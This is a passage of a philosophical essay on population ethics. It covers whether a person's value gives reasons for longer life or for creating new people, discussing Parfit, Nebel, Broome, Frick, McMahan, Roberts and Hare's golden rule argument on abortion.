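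If contents or experience are what matter, Ana's extra years are valuable because of something Ben's years could have too. The third explanation comes closest to line 3, since the valuable thing is Ana's existence. But it doesn't start from line 2 either, because Limbo Man could want to go on existing without any opinion about whether he is valuable.

### Does a person's value call for more life?

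David Velleman, one of the Kantians who hold that what is good for people matters only if the people themselves matter, applies this view to decisions about ending one's life. In "A Right of Self-Termination?", a chapter of *Beyond Price* (Velleman 2015), he recalls a philosopher saying that the pleasures of smoking were worth more to him than the years of life he might lose by it. Velleman, who had just started chemotherapy, felt insulted. He later decided this was because the smoker spoke as if only benefits and harms were at stake.

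Velleman bases the Kantian claim on Stephen Darwall's view that what is good for someone is what it would be rational to want for that person's sake. For example, someone who has done something shameful may hate herself so much that she stops caring whether her life goes well. A holiday might still be good for her, but she thinks this doesn't matter because she thinks she is worthless. Velleman concludes that when we treat people's welfare as important, we assume that they have a value of their own, which isn't just value for them or for anyone else. This gives some support to line 2, though a sceptic could reply that Ana's welfare matters only to people who happen to care about her.

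Velleman doesn't conclude from line 2 that Ana has a reason to live longer. Like Kant, he thinks we should respond to a person's value with respect, not by creating more people, and that respect doesn't always require us to keep people alive. Librarians sometimes destroy tattered books out of respect for them, and he thinks respect for a patient may similarly justify helping her die when unbearable pain is destroying her ability to choose her own ends.

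Velleman does think it is wrong for people to end their lives simply because they aren't getting enough out of them. In his view, they would be giving up a person for the sake of benefits that matter only because the person does. He compares them to someone who makes himself miserable to get rich, when money is worth having only because it can make him happy. So if Ana refused the treatment because she found life unrewarding, Velleman might object to her reason, but not on the ground that she would exist for less time.

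In *Suicide, Euthanasia and Human Dignity*, Klampfer (2001) defends terminally ill patients who ask for help in dying because of severe pain. He argues that pain is bad because of how it feels, whoever feels it, and that relieving it is good in itself as well as good for the patient. Velleman could reply, as Chappell did in the case of Bob, that we want to end someone's pain because it is bad for that person. Klampfer and Velleman would then disagree about whether the badness of pain depends on the sufferer's value, and it is hard to see how an example could settle this.

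Klampfer also borrows an objection from Kamm. Someone who sacrifices happiness for money defeats the purpose of money, which is to bring about happiness. But Velleman himself says that people aren't ends we have to bring about. So a patient can care more about relief from pain than about continuing to exist, without caring more about relief than about his own value. Velleman replies in a later chapter that he meant it is irrational to give up whatever makes something else worth caring about, not that relieving someone's unhappiness helps to produce the person.

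Klampfer's best objection is that the patient compares states of affairs when he decides, such as going on living in pain with dying and being free of it, or a longer life with a shorter and more pleasant one. He doesn't have to judge his own worth to do this, so we can't reliably infer from his ranking how much he thinks he is worth.

This is the gap in the bearer step again. If Klampfer is right, we can't infer from a patient's preference for death that he thinks he is worthless. We also can't infer from his value that living longer would be better for him, and Velleman would agree on this second point. But Klampfer hasn't ruled out that the patient's reasons are disrespectful. Someone can compare two states of affairs and still treat a person with contempt, as a man does when he weighs a colleague's humiliation against an afternoon's amusement.

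### A century of ecstasy or an endless drab life

Even if a person's value gives no reason for more life, what life contains might mean that more of it is always better. Derek Parfit tested this idea in "Overpopulation and the Quality of Life" (1986) by imagining a choice between two futures. In one, he lives for another hundred wonderful years. In the other, he lives for ever, but his life is always barely worth living. Nothing bad happens, and the only good things are muzak and potatoes. Parfit thought that the hundred wonderful years would be better for him, and that no amount of the drab life could be as good.

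This is hard to explain if we just add up the value of the years. Suppose each ecstatic year is worth 100 and each drab year is worth 1. The century is then worth 10,000, and the drab life is worth more once it lasts longer than 10,000 years. If experience itself adds 5 to every year, as in the example I used for Nagel, the century is worth 10,500 and each drab year is worth 6. The drab life then equals the century in value after only 1,750 years. Counting existence as valuable in itself would favor the drab life in the same way.

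Some people accept the result. The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart thought that an oyster-like life, with hardly any consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain, would be better than any human life if it lasted long enough. He knew that some moralists would find this repugnant but didn't think that was a good reason to reject it.

We can also agree with Parfit and still think that another drab year always makes the drab life better. Suppose that each year counts for 0.1 per cent less than the year before. The value of the drab life then keeps growing but never reaches 1,000, while the century of ecstasy is worth about 9,500. But bad years would count for less too. A year of agony worth −100 would subtract less than 0.005 if it came ten thousand years from now, so two extra drab days at the start would be enough to make it worth accepting. Few people would make that trade on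 behalf of their future selves.

Parfit's own view, that no amount of drab life could be as good, has a different problem. A million years at 99 seems better than a century at 100, and a much longer life at 98 seems better than that. If we go on like this, we eventually reach an endless life at 1. Parfit has to say that at some step, no amount of extra length can make up for a small loss of quality.

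Chappell argues that nobody can seriously deny that new good moments make a life better. Someone might hope to avoid these problems by denying it, by analogy with the view of many philosophers that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. But this denial would mean that an early death is harmless and that a century of bliss is no better than dying now. If you would prefer the bliss, you already reject it. This is also a good objection to Broome's speculation, because you can prefer the bliss even if you have no tasks left to finish.

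Chappell thinks we should look for a theory that gives more weight to quality. For example, we could say that years worth between 0 and 10 don't make a life better or worse. The drab years would then add nothing, and the century of ecstasy would be the better life. But a man whose remaining years would all be worth 5 would gain nothing by living them, even if he enjoyed most of his days. Chappell admits that such views have significant drawbacks.

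He adds that if we found a good theory of this kind, we could use it for populations too, and we wouldn't need to be neutral about creating happy people. Someone who is neutral about new people can reply that Ana already exists and would benefit from the extra years, whereas someone we never create doesn't lose anything.

### Nebel's argument from chances of existing

Jacob Nebel's "An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox" (2019) argues from what would be better for one person to what would be better for the world. It defends what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even if its members' lives were barely worth living.

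Nebel's argument, as Francis (2023) restates it in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, is about a person's chances of ever existing. It resembles Parfit's choice between ecstasy and drabness, with people in place of years, but Parfit's choice is about how long a person will live. The table gives illustrative numbers for how well a possible person's whole life would go.

| Prospect | One chance in a million | Otherwise |
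|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | She never exists |
| A+ | 101 | 1 |
| Z | 2 | 2 |

The argument has two stages. In the first, Nebel compares the prospects for one person:

1. A+ is better for her than A. If she would have existed anyway, her life is slightly better, and otherwise she gets a life worth living. Nebel calls the principle behind this the Probable Addition Principle.
2. Z is better for her than A+. It is prudent to take a small improvement that is almost certain to matter over a tiny chance of a huge one.
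3. So Z is better for her than A. A barely good life for certain is better than a tiny chance of a wonderful one.

In the second stage, we imagine a million separate groups of ten billion possible people. In one prospect, a lottery picks the only group that will ever exist, and its members all have lives worth 100. In the other, all the groups exist, and everyone has a life worth 2. According to the first stage, the second prospect is better for each possible person. Nebel assumes that if everyone has the same chances and there is no inequality in any outcome, a prospect that is better for each person is better overall. It also shouldn't matter which group wins the lottery. So ten quadrillion lives worth 2 are better than ten billion lives worth 100.

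Francis thinks the Probable Addition Principle is the weakest premise. Many philosophers hold that existing can't be better or worse for someone than never existing. He shows that they can't accept the principle if they also think that we may ignore any possibility in which two prospects have the same outcome. Suppose that a fair coin decides what happens to a possible person:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
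|---|---|---|
| First | A good life | She never exists |
| Second | A better life | A good life |
| Third | A good life | A better life |

By the Probable Addition Principle, the second prospect is better for her than the first. The third is as good as the second, so it is also better than the first. But the first and third differ only if the coin lands tails. If we ignore the case where it lands heads, we have to say that a better life would be better for her than never existing, which these philosophers deny.

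They could refuse to ignore heads. But Nebel's own defence of his principle also assumes that shared outcomes can be ignored, and it is much less convincing without that assumption. Francis compares two prospects. The first offers a 1 per cent chance of 101 good years, a 0.001 per cent chance of a slightly bad life, and otherwise no life at all. The second offers a 1.001 per cent chance of 101 good years and otherwise just one good year. If the person exists, her life will almost certainly be excellent under the first prospect and mediocre under the second. It isn't obvious that the second is better for her.

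None of this should worry Ana, because she will have existed whether or not she gets the treatment. She can think that twenty more good years would be better for her than none without thinking that it was better for her to exist than never to have existed. Her reason for wanting those years also doesn't commit her to the Probable Addition Principle.

Rejecting that principle is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Francis gives another argument for the conclusion, using the weaker principle that a chance of a good life, and otherwise no life, is better for someone than a chance of a bad life, and otherwise no life.

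Someone might object that if existing is good in itself, a large chance of a slightly bad life could be better than a small chance of a good one. Francis answers that we should already include the value of existing when we judge which lives are bad. If existing adds 5 to the value of every year, a year is bad only if its contents are worth less than −5. So people who value existence as such can rate drab lives more highly, but they have no reason to want a life that is bad overall.

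Francis thinks that to reject this second argument, we would have to deny that what is better for each possible person is better overall, even when everyone has the same chances and there is no inequality. He is inclined to accept the Repugnant Conclusion instead, but he takes denying that principle seriously as an option. Nebel also suggests that we may value the love, creativity and pleasure in wonderful lives mainly as good things for the world to contain, and not because they are good for the people who have them. Someone who thought about Ana's next twenty years this way could want them very much, but mainly for the sake of the friendships and creative work in them.

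## A couple deciding whether to have a child

The twenty years that Ana hopes to gain would be part of her own life. "More of me" can also mean a new person who has whatever makes me valuable, and the usual way to create such a person is to have a child. Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child and are confident that the child would have a good life. They have already considered how a baby would affect their sleep and savings. Now they ask whether the goodness of the child's own life is a further reason to have the child.

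Gregory Kavka argued in "The Futurity Problem" (1978) that we have a reason to create future lives because they would be valuable. Present lives are valuable because of certain properties, which might include love, enjoyment and achievement, and future lives would share those properties.

Most of this is hard to deny, but the last step infers a reason to make sure somebody lives a life from the value that life would have once somebody was living it. A mother of two may be certain that she would love a third child as much as the others, and that the child would deserve her love, without seeing this as a reason to have one. Kavka needs the premise that whatever makes a life valuable also counts in favour of there being more lives like it. Hedonists accept this about pleasure, but Kant's followers can deny it about the capacity for rational choice, which they think calls for respect.

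### Narveson's two arguments

Suppose the couple decide they would be slightly happier without a child, and so they don't have one. Few people would say they had acted wrongly. As Broome points out in his half of Broome and Morton, we usually think the good life their child would have had didn't count in favor of having it, not that the couple's happiness outweighed it. This is the neutrality intuition, that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. The intuition doesn't extend to bad lives. If the child would be in constant agony, nearly everyone thinks this is a reason not to have it.

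In 1967, Jan Narveson gave two arguments for the view that we are, as he later put it, "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". One is that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and existing isn't better for a person than never existing, so creating a person doesn't in itself make the outcome better.

But the same reasoning seems to apply to the child in agony. If existing can't be better for someone than never existing, it presumably can't be worse either, so creating this child wouldn't make the outcome worse. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) describe the usual response in *Population Ethics*, which is that agony is bad for the child even if it isn't worse than never existing, and that this is enough to make the outcome worse. But then a happy life is good for the child in the same way, and Narveson has to explain why this doesn't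 make the outcome better.

His other argument is that we owe our duties to individuals, and we can't owe anyone a duty to create them, because if we didn't create them, there would be nobody we had failed. This explains the difference between the two children. If the couple create a child who lives in agony, there is someone who can complain, and if they don't create a happy child, there isn't. But the argument shows only that the couple have no duty to the child. They could still have a reason to create it, just as I can have a reason to buy a stranger lunch without owing it to her.

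### Three options for one child

Broome asked whether we can state the neutrality intuition precisely, as a claim about which outcomes are better than others. The natural way is to ignore the extra person. If two outcomes contain the same people, except that one also contains somebody with a good life, the better outcome is the one that is better for the people who exist in both. Broome calls this the constituency principle.

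He tests it on a couple who can choose whether to have a child and how to provide for it. The numbers stand for how well the child's whole life would go, and a positive number means a good life. The couple's choices affect nobody else.

| Option | Child's welfare |
|---|---|
| No child | Never exists |
| A child with a modest life | 1 |
| The same child with a better life | 2 |

The principle implies that having no child is exactly as good as having the child at 1, and exactly as good as having the child at 2, because in each comparison everyone who exists in both outcomes does equally well. But having the child at 2 is better than having the child at 1, because the child exists in both outcomes and is better off at 2. This is a contradiction, because two outcomes that are each exactly as good as a third must be equally good.

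In Broome's second example, the couple already have one child and could have another.

| Option | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|
| One child | 5 | Never exists |
| Two children, unequal shares | 6 | 1 |
| Two children, equal shares | 4 | 4 |

If the shares were unequal, the first child might gain from having a sibling because the second would do most of the chores. The principle ranks unequal shares above having one child, because the first child gets 6 instead of 5. Equal shares look better than unequal ones, since they produce more total welfare and divide it fairly. But the principle also ranks having one child above equal shares, because the first child gets 5 instead of 4. Each option is therefore worse than one of the others, so the couple has no best option. Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox has much the same structure.

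Broome's third example doesn't need the assumption that equal shares are better than unequal ones, which someone might blame for the problem. It involves three possible children, whom we can call Ivy, Jack and Kim.

| Option | Ivy | Jack | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | Never exists |
| Second | 2 | Never exists | Never exists |
| Third | 3 | Never exists | 1 |

Ivy is the only child who exists in both the first and second outcomes, so the constituency principle ranks the second above the first. It ranks the third above the second for the same reason. But the first and third outcomes each contain one child at 3 and one at 1, differing only in who these children are, so they must be equally good. The principle is therefore false.

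Larry Temkin draws a different lesson from examples like the second. He thinks different considerations may be relevant to different comparisons, so one outcome can be better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first. Broome answers that being better means having more goodness, and that comparisons of how much of a property things have cannot be circular. "To the left of" can be circular when people sit at a round table, but leftness is not a property they have in different amounts. Temkin could deny that goodness is a property that things have in different amounts, but he would still have difficulty with Ivy, because her welfare is the relevant consideration in both comparisons.

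We could also say what the couple ought to do without saying what is better. They ought to choose unequal shares over one child, equal shares over unequal shares, and one child over equal shares. These instructions don't contradict each other, since each applies to a different pair of options. But they don't help a couple who have all three options, and they don't explain why anyone should choose an option that isn't better.

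### Goods for a child who may never exist

In the first example, a sensible solution seems to be that it doesn't matter whether the couple have a child, but if they do, they should give it the better life. Broome tries to express this by treating the child's welfare as a conditional good, which gives nobody a reason to create the child.

This works as advice in the first example. The couple shouldn't choose the modest life when the better one is available, and they may choose the better life or have no child. Broome could accept a contradiction about which outcomes are equally good if the idea always led to advice like this. But in the second example it leads to the same circle as before, and a couple with all three options get no advice, so he abandons it.

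The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed that what is better depends on which population is judging. Each population gives full weight to the welfare of its own members and less to that of outsiders, including people who don't exist yet. Suppose outsiders get a weight *w* between 0 and 1. For the family with one child, having no more children is worth 5, and having a second and giving both equal shares is worth 4 + 4*w*. Relative to this family, having only one child is therefore better when *w* is below one quarter.

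Dasgupta tells the family to decide in two stages, rather than simply choose whatever is best relative to them. They first find the best option for each possible population, counting all its members equally. At this stage, equal shares beat unequal shares by 8 to 7. They then compare equal shares with having one child, this time giving the second child the lower weight. So they should stop at one child if *w* is below one quarter, and have two with equal shares if it is higher.

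Broome objects that Dasgupta would have to set *w* at zero to preserve the neutrality intuition. Otherwise the couple in the first example would have to have a child whenever the child would have a good life. But Dasgupta justifies the lower weight by saying that members of a community have special claims on each other, and it is hard to believe that any community may ignore outsiders completely. Broome also thinks Dasgupta's account misrepresents the intuition from the start, because it treats a possible child as an outsider whose interest in existing we may discount, when a possible child has no such interest.

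Broome also objects that we can't tell what "better relative to the family" means. Before the second child exists, unequal shares are worth 6 + *w* to the family and equal shares are worth 4 + 4*w*, so unequal shares are better relative to the family whenever *w* is below two thirds. Yet if the couple could settle the shares before conceiving, they plausibly ought to choose equal ones, and he thinks Dasgupta would agree. Relative betterness is supposed to be a moral ranking, but here it ranks unequal shares above the equal shares the couple plausibly ought to choose.

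### Value that depends on the people who decide

David Heyd (1992), in *Genethics*, makes value relative in a more radical way. He begins with the Book of Genesis, where God looks at the world he has made and sees that it is very good. Heyd asks whom it was good for. He thinks being created couldn't have been good for Adam and Eve, because there was nobody whose situation it improved. He suggests that it was good for God, who wanted to see his image multiply.

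Heyd thinks that nothing can be of value unless there is someone for whom it is valuable. If there is no God, human beings fill this role. When new people come into existence, the world gains subjects for whom things can be valuable, not "precious and valuable furniture". The couple's child would be one of these subjects, but its existence can be valuable only to people who already exist, such as its parents. On his view, having children is therefore a precondition of morality rather than a duty it imposes.

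Heyd's view avoids Broome's complaint about outsiders in waiting, because it gives a possible child no interests that anyone could discount. If Heyd is right, Kavka's argument also fails at its last step. Kavka can say that the child's life would be valuable to the child, but on Heyd's view this gives the parents no reason to have the child unless they want one or would benefit from having one.

The child in agony is again a problem for Heyd's view. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, says that the view gives us no reason not to create someone who would suffer intensely for decades with no means of escape, and he finds this impossible to believe. Heyd hopes to soften such results by pointing out that people generally want their children to flourish, and that parents and children share many years of their lives. These facts would restrain most couples.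 But if a couple didn't care how their child fared, we would still think that the child's suffering was a reason not to create it, and that this reason came from the child.

### Are people too valuable to compare?

Adam Morton, who wrote the other half of Broome's paper, thinks the neutrality intuition involves no contradiction if some outcomes are incomparable. In the first example, he would say that having no child is not better than, worse than, or exactly as good as having the child at 1 or at 2. We can then say without contradiction that the child is better off at 2. The circle in the second example disappears too, because having one child is incomparable with both ways of having two.

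Morton also explains why neutrality about creating people doesn't make us neutral about killing them. We can picture an outcome as a list of numbers, one for how well the life of each person who ever lives goes. Having a child adds a number. Killing somebody usually lowers their number but doesn't remove it, because they have still lived. So we can compare the outcomes and say that the killing made things worse. Ana's treatment would likewise raise a number already on the list.

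Morton explains that the outcomes are incomparable because people are so valuable. Outcomes with different people in them contain different things of infinite value, and we often can't rank these. Two endless lists of numbers may both lack a finite total, but we can still rank them if one has the higher number in every place. If each list is higher in some places, this method gives no ranking. Morton concludes, "People are valuable but creating them is not." He accepts line 2 in the strongest possible form but denies that line 4 follows from it. He admits that his reasoning depends on some dubious assumptions.

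One of them concerns bad lives. A child in agony is as valuable a person as any other. If the value of persons makes different populations incomparable, a world with this child should be incomparable with a world without it. Morton wants to say that creating such a child makes things worse, at least when its life would be so bad that death would be better, but he has to add this as a separate principle because it doesn't follow from the value of persons.

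He also worries that complete incomparability is a "cop-out", because we sometimes need to compare populations of different sizes. He suggests choosing a benchmark. For example, we might judge that the changes in population and living standards between 500 BC and 1900 were an improvement overall. We could count any later change as an improvement if it brings at least as much extra good per extra person as those changes did. But nobody has to accept this benchmark, and a couple who preferred another wouldn't be making a mistake.

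Broome raised a different objection in *Weighing Lives* (2004). He considers the idea that adding a person is neutral because the outcomes are incomparable, and argues that this kind of neutrality is "greedy" because it cancels out real losses. We can see this if we add to the second example a fourth option in which the first child stays at 5 and the second child exists at 1.

1. Adding the second child at 1, with no effect on the first, is neutral. So this fourth option is not worse than having one child.
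2. Equal shares, with both children at 4, are better than the fourth option.
3. Suppose equal shares were worse than having one child. The fourth option would then be worse still, which contradicts the first line.
4. So equal shares are not worse than having one child.

Yet the first child is worse off under equal shares than as an only child, and the only other change is the addition of someone whose existence is supposed to be neutral. If that addition doesn't count either way, it shouldn't be able to cancel the first child's loss.

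Broome eventually gave up the neutrality intuition and concluded that adding a person is neutral at only one level of welfare, though that level may be vague. Adding people above it makes the world better, and adding people below it makes the world worse. In the second example, the parents' welfare is the same in every option, so we only need to subtract the neutral level from each child's welfare and add up the results.

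| Neutral level | One child | Unequal shares | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Each row gives a consistent ranking. If the neutral level is 0, we have the total view. If it is 4, the couple would do best to stop at one child. But a level above 0 has the unpleasant consequence that adding one terrible life can be better than adding many good ones. If the level is 2.5, a thousand people with good lives at 2 would make the world worse by 500, while one person with a terrible life at −100 would make it worse by 102.5.

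### Frick on promises and children

Johann Frick takes up the idea Broome abandoned but applies it to reasons instead of goodness. In "Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry" (2020), he compares having a child with making a promise. If I promise to help you move house, I have a reason to turn up. It doesn't follow that I have a reason to make more promises so that I can keep them. But if I know I would break a promise, I have a reason not to make it.

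All of this follows if I have reason to ensure that, if I make a promise, I keep it. I can comply either by keeping my promises or by not making any. Frick thinks that the couple similarly have reason to ensure that, if they have a child, its life goes well. They comply equally well by having a happy child or by having none, and fail to comply only if they have an unhappy child.

Like Velleman, Frick thinks that people's welfare matters because people matter, and he rejects the view that welfare is simply something we should promote. If he is right, the good things in a possible life can't give us a reason to create the person, because our reason to care about those things comes from the person they would be good for. This is the best explanation we have seen of why someone could agree with Kavka that future lives would be just as valuable as ours and still reject his conclusion.

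Frick speaks of reasons, so he avoids saying that one outcome is exactly as good as each of two others that aren't equally good. But he still needs to say what the couple in Broome's second example should do when they have all three options. They might reason that unequal shares would wrong the second child, who could have had 4, and that equal shares would make the first child worse off, and so decide to have only one child. But this conclusion depends on how we weigh one child's complaint against the other's, which the comparison with promises doesn't settle.

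Risk raises a further problem, because every child has some chance of a life that isn't worth living. If that chance counts against having a child, and the much larger chance of a happy life doesn't count in favour, then the child's interests give the couple only reasons against. *Population Ethics* describes the same problem on a larger scale. In its example, nearly everyone in the world has an excellent life, but a few people have a rare disease that makes their lives not worth living. If good lives count for nothing, an empty world would be better. *Population Ethics* holds that any view on which a flourishing world is no better than a barren rock misunderstands what makes a world good.

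### A reason to create happy people

People who hold the total view think a happy life is good, so adding one makes the world better. They can therefore weigh the child's likely happiness against the small chance of misery, and they can give the couple a reason to have a child even if nobody else would benefit.

But this isn't much help to someone who wants there to be more of *me*, since any equally happy child would be just as good. The couple might do more good by helping another family to afford a child, or by improving the lives of people who already exist, though the view gives them no priority. Creating someone with a wellbeing of 100 would be slightly better than raising an existing person's wellbeing from 1 to 100, because it adds 100 to the total instead of 99.

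McMahan looks for a position between this and neutrality. He is replying to Christopher Belshaw, who holds that we always have a reason to prevent the bad things in a life, but have a reason to produce the good things only if somebody desires them. Belshaw concludes that, considering only the child, creating it is wrong even if its life would be worth living.

McMahan answers with a case like Parfit's about the woman who could wait to conceive. If a couple wait six weeks while the woman takes medication, they will have a child with a normal sense of smell, instead of a different child who can hardly smell anything and so enjoys food less. Most of us think they should wait. But on Belshaw's view the extra good in the later child's life is no reason to wait, because that child doesn't exist and so can't desire anything.

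McMahan agrees with Narveson that existing can't be better for someone than never existing. He thinks it can still be good for them, and he calls the good things in a life we create *noncomparative* benefits. Benefits to people who will exist anyway are *comparative*, because those people would be worse off without them. He ranks our reasons as follows, from strongest to weakest, where the harms and benefits are all the same size:

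1. not to harm someone who will exist anyway
2. not to create someone whose life will contain the harm
3. to benefit someone who will exist anyway
4. to create someone whose life will contain the benefit

The couple have a reason to have a happy child, but a stronger reason to do as much good for a child they already have. This fits what many parents think when they ask whether they can afford another child. McMahan states this ranking without arguing for it at length and admits that it has awkward consequences.

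One of these concerns the choice between two possible children. Suppose the couple could have a child at 10, a different child at 6, or none. Most people feel that the reason to prefer the child at 10 to the child at 6 is stronger than the reason to prefer it to no child. McMahan finds this puzzling, because having the child at 10 gains only 4 over having the child at 6, but 10 over having no child. Frick has an advantage here, because he can say that the couple need not have a child, but once they have decided to have one, they have reason to choose the child whose life would go better.

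Giving harms more weight than benefits when we create someone also leads to a problem like the one with a positive neutral level. Suppose harms count twice as much. A life containing 6 units of good and 4 of bad would be worth living, but it would count as 6 − 8, or −2. A hundred such lives would count as −200, while one life containing only 50 units of bad would count as −100. We would have a stronger reason not to create the hundred people with lives worth living than not to create the one with a terrible life. McMahan thinks there may be a way to avoid this result, but he calls the problems with his view serious.

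### Does it matter that someone never exists?

Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, replies to an unpublished paper in which McMahan defends the same kind of reason and uses it to explain why human extinction would be so bad. She grants him more than most defenders of neutrality would. She agrees that people who never exist matter for their own sakes, and she even thinks that existing can be better for someone than never existing. So she accepts that never existing can be a loss, but she denies that this kind of loss counts morally. In her view, a person's loss counts against an outcome only if the person exists in that outcome.

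McMahan argues that if the misery of a possible child gives us a reason not to create it, the happiness of a possible child should give us a reason to create it. Roberts can explain why the two cases differ, because she counts a person's loss only if the person exists in the outcome where they suffer it. The miserable child's loss therefore counts, but the happy child's doesn't, since the happy child would suffer a loss only by never existing.

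Her view also gives a new answer to Broome's first example. She would say that the modest life is worse than having no child, because the child suffers an avoidable loss by getting 1 instead of 2. The better life and no child are then equally good, and there is no contradiction. But if the better life weren't available, the modest life would be as good as having no child. The ranking of two options therefore depends on whether there is a third, which *Population Ethics* lists among the standard problems for views like hers. This seems less strange here than it sounds, since whether the parents have let their child down depends on what else they could have done for it.

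McMahan's other argument is about a distant planet that we could populate. Most of the people there would have lives well worth living, but a much smaller number would have bad lives. If happy lives count for nothing, it seems we must leave the planet empty, which McMahan and Roberts both find hard to accept. Roberts replies that we may populate it because each possible person has a very good chance of a happy life. She compares this with a parent whose existing child will have a life at wellbeing level 0 unless the parent takes a gamble. The gamble will probably make the child's life much better but might make it terrible, and it can be permissible even if it turns out badly.

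This helps the couple too, because their child would probably be happy. But it works only if nobody knows who will be unlucky. If we could tell in advance which people on the planet would have bad lives, but couldn't create the others without them, the choice would no longer be a good gamble for those people, and Roberts would need another reason to permit it. She also holds that the populated planet is a worse outcome than the empty one, even though we are permitted to choose it. Anyone who thinks a mostly happy world is better than an empty one will disagree.

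Roberts's best objection to McMahan's middle position is about trade-offs. Suppose a two-year-old's welfare falls from 10 to 0, and somebody offers to make up for it by creating twenty happy children. Roberts doesn't think this would be enough, and she asks how many children would be. If creating happy people is good but less important than helping existing ones, it seems some number must be enough. McMahan could answer, as he does about killing, that we have a separate duty not to sacrifice one child for others. But if the choice is only about which good to bring about, he has to accept that enough new children would outweigh the two-year-old's loss.

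Defenders of neutrality disagree about whether we may create a happy person when doing so would make an existing person worse off, as equal shares do to the first child in Broome's example. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley calls their views hard if they forbid the couple to have the second child, and soft if they permit it when the child's life would be good enough but never require it. He rejects all these views. Using cases in which one person divides into two, he argues that they either face problems much like those of the total view or stop being distinctively about the people whom our choices affect.

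In the unpublished paper that Roberts quotes, McMahan describes a dilemma for his own side. If the reason to create happy people is weak, the couple is permitted to stay childless because they would rather travel, but we also have less reason to prevent human extinction than many of us believe. If the reason is strong enough to explain why extinction would be so terrible, people have a duty to have children far more often than most of us will accept.

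## Being glad to have been born as a reason to create others

McMahan and Roberts disagree about whether the happiness of a child who doesn't exist yet is a reason to create it. Another argument starts with people who already exist and are glad of it. Ana, for example, is glad that her parents had her. If they did something good for her, it seems only fair that she should do the same for somebody else. Her reasoning starts close to line 1, since she values her own existence, and ends close to line 4, with a reason to create another person. But it relies on fairness rather than on her intrinsic value.

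### Hare's golden rule

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare developed this argument in *Abortion and the Golden Rule* (1975). He begins with the rule that we should do to others as we wish them to do to us. He first changes the tense, so that we should do to others what we wish they had done to us. He then replaces the wish with gladness about something that really happened, so that we should do to others what we are glad they did to us. He thinks neither change affects the spirit of the rule.

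Most of us are glad that nobody ended the pregnancy that led to our birth. So, other things being equal, we shouldn't end a pregnancy that will produce somebody with a life like ours. The new person's life only has to be like ours in whatever makes us glad to have been born, not in tastes or talents, so the rule covers anyone who would be glad to have been born. Hare thinks people who aren't glad they were born should follow the rule too, because even they wish that, if they had been going to be glad, nobody would have aborted them.

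Ana is also glad that her parents conceived her. Hare accepts that this implies a duty to procreate as well as a duty not to abort. He doesn't think it matters that the egg and the sperm are still separate. If I have a duty to open a door that needs two keys, I have that duty even if one of the keys is still in my pocket.

Hare points out that duties to bring children into existence can conflict, so the argument need not forbid all abortion or require enormous families, as it may seem to. A woman may be able to have this child or a later one, but not both. To decide between them, he asks us to imagine living the lives of everyone affected, one after another in random order. In some turns we might get no life at all.

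Hare says that a normal pregnancy has about an 80 per cent chance of producing a living child. Suppose a woman who ended her pregnancy would then have a 50 per cent chance of having a child she wouldn't otherwise have. If each child's life would be worth 10, continuing is worth 8 on average and ending the pregnancy is worth 5. But if she has caught rubella and this child's life would be worth only 3, continuing is worth 2.4, which is less than 5, so she should end the pregnancy. Hare concludes that there is a presumption against abortion, which the mother's own interests can often outweigh.

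Hare limits population in the same way. Even if we could produce adults by waving a wand, we would eventually reach a point where each additional person burdened others by more than that person gained. Hare admits that this gives the same answer as the total view.

Hare (1990) tried to improve the argument. He assumed that the abortion takes place before the fetus can feel anything, or under anaesthetic, so the main concern is the person the fetus would have become.

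### Does being glad create a duty?

George Sher (1977), replying to Hare in the same journal, and Boonin (1997), in *Against the Golden Rule Argument Against Abortion*, both reject the argument. One reason to agree with them is that we are often glad that people did things they had no duty to do. If a neighbour paid for Ana to go to university, it would be generous of Ana to do the same for a stranger, but few people would think she has to.

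Hare could answer that she has a duty when other things are equal, but that they seldom are, because university is expensive. That makes the duty much weaker, but the couple would still have some reason to have a child, which the neutrality intuition denies. Hare wouldn't be persuaded if they felt they had no such reason, because he thinks these feelings come from our upbringing and that we need an argument to decide which of them to keep.

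A second problem is who counts as "others". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Abortion* considers the reply that the golden rule is plausible only for beings with full moral status, meaning those who count as much as an ordinary adult. We don't think we should treat a dog just as we would want people to treat us. If the rule has this limit, someone who uses it against abortion must first show that a fetus has full moral status. The rule is even harder to apply to conception, because before conception nobody exists to have a moral status.

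Hare replies that it would be strange if an act could escape being wrong by preventing its victim from existing. He says that if we behaved so badly that the next generation was half the size it would have been, we would have done badly by it. He thinks it would be odd to add that if we behaved even worse and there was no next generation, we wouldn't have done badly by it at all.

Neither reply is likely to persuade someone who is neutral about creating people. She thinks nobody wrongs a happy child by not creating it, so there is no wrong to avoid. If the next generation were half the size but just as happy, she would also deny that we had treated its members badly.

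Hare also has to say whom the duty is owed to. He thinks we can identify a possible person as, for instance, the one who will be born if a certain couple start having sex in exactly five minutes. Meyers (2005), in *Abortion, the Golden Rule, and the Indeterminacy of Potential Persons*, discusses this problem, which is bigger for contraception than for abortion because a fetus already has its genes, whereas before conception millions of sperm could each lead to a different person. Hare compares this to a lottery run on a computer, where we could predict the winner if we knew enough about how the machine worked.

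A more familiar worry about the golden rule is that it lets people impose their own preferences on others. A man who loves surprise parties might throw one for a shy friend. *Golden rule reasoning, moral judgment, and law* judges Hare's attempt to avoid this the most successful of several, though it grants that his approach is open to criticism when he applies it to abortion. Hare asks whether the child will be glad to have been born, not whether the parents would enjoy living the child's life. But a defender of neutrality can agree with Hare that the child would be glad, and with Kavka that its life would be valuable, and still deny that either is a reason to create it.

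### Carlsmith and the person-creating machine

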